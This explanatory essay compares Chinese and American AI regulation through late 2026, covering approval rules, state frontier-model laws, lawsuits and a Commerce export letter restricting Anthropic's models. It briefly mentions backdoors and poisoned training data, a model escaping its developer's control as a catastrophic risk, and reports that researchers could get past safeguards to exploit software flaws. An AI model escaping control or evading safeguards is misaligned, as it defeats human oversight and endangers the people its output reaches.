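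In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), CAC official Wang Zhiwei acknowledges that China still lacks regular professional testing to check models' safety guardrails and to find poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components.

Binding requirements could still follow, because the 90% test also began as a technical document and the approval process made it binding in practice. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes proposals for eight new standards on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Six are priorities for the next one to two years. They focus on everyday security problems such as data leaks but also include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

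### Did the rules hold Chinese companies back?

China's rules held back its AI companies at first, according to Sheehan. Some companies waited several months for regulators to approve their models. Others saw the requirements and gave up on generative AI in favour of industrial uses of AI. When the generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, China's best models were already far behind American ones, and the gap looked likely to grow.

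The gap between Chinese and American AI shrank, and by early 2025 DeepSeek's models were good enough to send American technology stocks down. Sheehan thinks the way China regulated helped to limit the burden on companies. Regulators left many details to technical standards that companies helped to shape, and after years of meetings with developers they understood the technology better, which made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

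The research exemption probably mattered too, because a Chinese laboratory can train and improve a model for as long as it likes without approval. Such rules can delay a product without slowing the research behind it very much.

Sheehan cautions that this doesn't mean the rules caused the catch-up, and American companies have regained some of their lead over the past year because they have more capital and computing power. China's experience also cannot show how much faster its companies would have moved without the rules, or what became of those that gave up on generative AI in 2023.

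## Are American rules weaker?

At the national level, American rules are mostly weaker than China's. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general AI law, and no federal agency has to approve a chatbot before the public can use it. In his two main orders on the subject, from December 2025 and June 2026, President Trump warned against burdensome regulation. Including state laws and lawsuits changes this comparison, as does the Commerce Department's treatment of two AI models in June 2026.

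### Federal policy

The December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty state ones. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directs the Commerce Department to list the state laws it finds onerous, and states with laws on that list can lose part of their federal broadband money. The order asks for a pre-emption bill that spares laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

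The order doesn't repeal anything. A president can sue states and attach some conditions to grants, but displacing a state law takes an act of Congress, a court ruling or a valid federal regulation.

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, covers frontier models that are good at hacking. The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models count. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This section of the order states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The think tank CSIS, in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, took this as evidence that opponents of regulation still had the upper hand in the White House.

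Two days after Trump signed it, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use or deploy them. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Breaking the safety requirements could cost them up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard for state legislation into a federal maximum.

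In July, Obernolte and Franklin introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. The bill would require independent audits and incident reports, and would require more of large developers than of small ones, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). By mid-September, lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, but a quick result looked unlikely, according to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December.

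### What the states require

California's law on frontier models has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. When they release a new model, they must publish a report on how they assessed these risks. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

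In December 2025, New York's governor signed a similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee them. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office wants to move all three laws to the federal level and says the resulting standards would cover transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection.

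These laws are less demanding than the Chinese approval process in one basic way. A developer in California sets its own risk thresholds and has to publish and follow its plan, but no official grades the model or can block its launch. But the laws cover a subject that China's binding rules leave out. Pre-emption would not necessarily weaken American rules on this subject, since a fine of $1 million a day could quickly exceed anything the three states can impose.

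State AI rules can be narrowed before they take effect, as Colorado's were. In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, aimed at discrimination by "high-risk" systems. Industry lobbied against it, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the governor who had signed it wanted it simplified. On 14 May 2026 he signed a replacement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it drops the old requirements for risk management and impact assessments. The new law applies when software materially influences a decision about, for example, a person's job, loan or medical care. Companies must tell people beforehand that they use such software. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it, and the person can ask for human review.

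Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a problem first. The privacy group EPIC complains that individuals can't sue and that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use the software it covers.

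The CAC also dropped the strictest requirements from its generative AI measures before they took effect, but it did so at the draft stage and within three months, whereas Colorado spent two years on a law that never applied to anyone.

### Paying for harm afterwards

American companies can release most AI products without asking permission, but they can be sued afterwards. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books, but not build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). The settlement was larger than the CAC's fine on Didi, which was about $1.2 billion. Chinese courts also hear copyright cases about AI, but the awards can be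 tiny. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) against a company whose image generator had copied the superhero Ultraman.

States can sue as well. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion for running facial recognition on people's photos without their consent. It had introduced the feature in 2011 and switched it off in 2021, so the settlement came thirteen years after the launch. Regulators carrying out a Chinese-style security assessment might have found the problem before the launch, or they might have focused on political content and missed it.

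The threat of a billion-dollar settlement gives companies a strong reason to be careful, even those that no AI law covers. But it works poorly against the dangers California's law addresses, because courts mostly compensate people for harm that has already happened. If a model could help build a weapon, nobody has a legal claim until someone uses it to do harm.

### The June 2026 export order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. By June it was offering two advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed his voluntary framework, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that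 the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

Press reports traced the letter to another American company, which had warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and common to other models. It also said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

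On 26 June a second letter let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed unavailable. The same day OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

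The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for a particular transaction, and has often done so for chip sales to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. One of the two provisions the letter cites concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement also covered Canadians and Germans.

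More fundamentally, the department may have had no power over access to a chatbot. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call that exchange a release of the underlying technology. The department itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have this power. The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary compiled software, yet the rules on releases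 to foreigners inside the United States exempt such software. On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It says that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Conner wrote both that analysis and a later one for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so they aren't independent opinions. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on 26 June. Its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. PYMNTS's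 *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the technology industry soon wanted a return to Biden-style regulation.

The June order's promise not to require licences applies only to its own section on frontier models, and Lutnick relied on export law, which the order left untouched. Conner therefore goes slightly too far in calling the letter a stark contradiction of that promise. Still, it is hard to see how OpenAI could treat the government's request as optional two weeks after the Anthropic shutdown. In those weeks, a frontier developer in the United States needed the government's consent in practice, whether or not the law required it.

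It is less certain whether that became a lasting system. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explained that Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, went to court for information about the framework. In mid-October, Conner's open questions still included which models the framework covers. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) found no change.

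### Does an unpublished order count?

The June letter was binding on Anthropic even though it was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Wilfully breaking export-control law can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison, and the company took two of its best products off the market within hours. The letter was one of the harshest actions either government has taken against an AI developer, and a comparison of strictness would be incomplete without it.

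The letter is harder to count as a rule, because other developers couldn't read it to find out what they had to do, and it set no test that a safer version of Fable could have passed. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, had warned four days earlier that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking. China is more open, at least for chatbots, since anyone can read its national standard, while the American threshold for a dangerous model is classified. But Chinese approval also involves discretion, in the rounds of testing by local CAC offices.

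Anthropic could still train more powerful models under the letter, just as a Chinese laboratory can under the research exemption in the Chinese measures.

### Military AI

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of security and technology, correctly argued in 2023 that the United States had published rules for military AI and China had not. The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

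China has published nothing comparable for its armed forces. It has issued diplomatic papers, including one in 2021 that called for human control over weapons, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These are statements of position and contain no instructions for Chinese officers or weapons designers. China may have internal rules that outsiders can't see.

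The American directive is weaker than it may sound. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can waive the reviews in an urgent case, and outsiders can't check whether it carries them out. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security noted that the dispute has led some people to suspect the June letter singled out Anthropic for political reasons.

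### The two countries side by side

| | Coverage | Duties before release | Largest penalties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | China: recommendation feeds and public chatbots. US: models that federal agencies buy | China: keyword lists and test questions. US: contract terms | China: 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) or suspension. US: loss of the contract | China: warnings, blocked services. US: left to the agency that buys the model |
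| Synthetic media | China: nearly all AI-generated content online. US: intimate images nationally; elections and labelling in some states | China: visible and hidden labels. US: labelling tools in California | China: as above for banned content. US: prison for intimate images; $5,000 a day in California for missing labels | China: campaigns against apps, mostly with mild sanctions. US: scattered cases, some with large fines |
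| Consumer chatbots | China: services open to the public. US: companion chatbots in some states | China: filing, testing and approval. US: no approval; safety procedures for companions | China: as above, or removal. US: $15,000 a day in New York; damages elsewhere | China: refusals and app removals. US: mainly lawsuits |
| Frontier-model danger | China: voluntary framework. US: state laws and export controls | China: no required tests. US: published risk plans; federal testing, voluntary on paper | China: none specific. US: $1 million to $3 million per violation; prison under export law | China: no binding duty to enforce. US: two models withdrawn for 19 days |
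| Military use | China: no published rules. US: autonomous weapons | China: unknown. US: senior review | None published for either | Not visible in either |

China is most clearly stricter than the United States on political content. The American rule comes from a July 2025 order against "woke AI", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it, and the First Amendment would stop most attempts to impose such a rule on everyone.

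Synthetic media is harder to judge because China's labelling duties are much broader, but the best-known American penalty is larger than any labelling penalty reported in China. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million under a caller ID law, because he had disguised the number they came from. That law wouldn't have applied if he had posted the same recording on a website.
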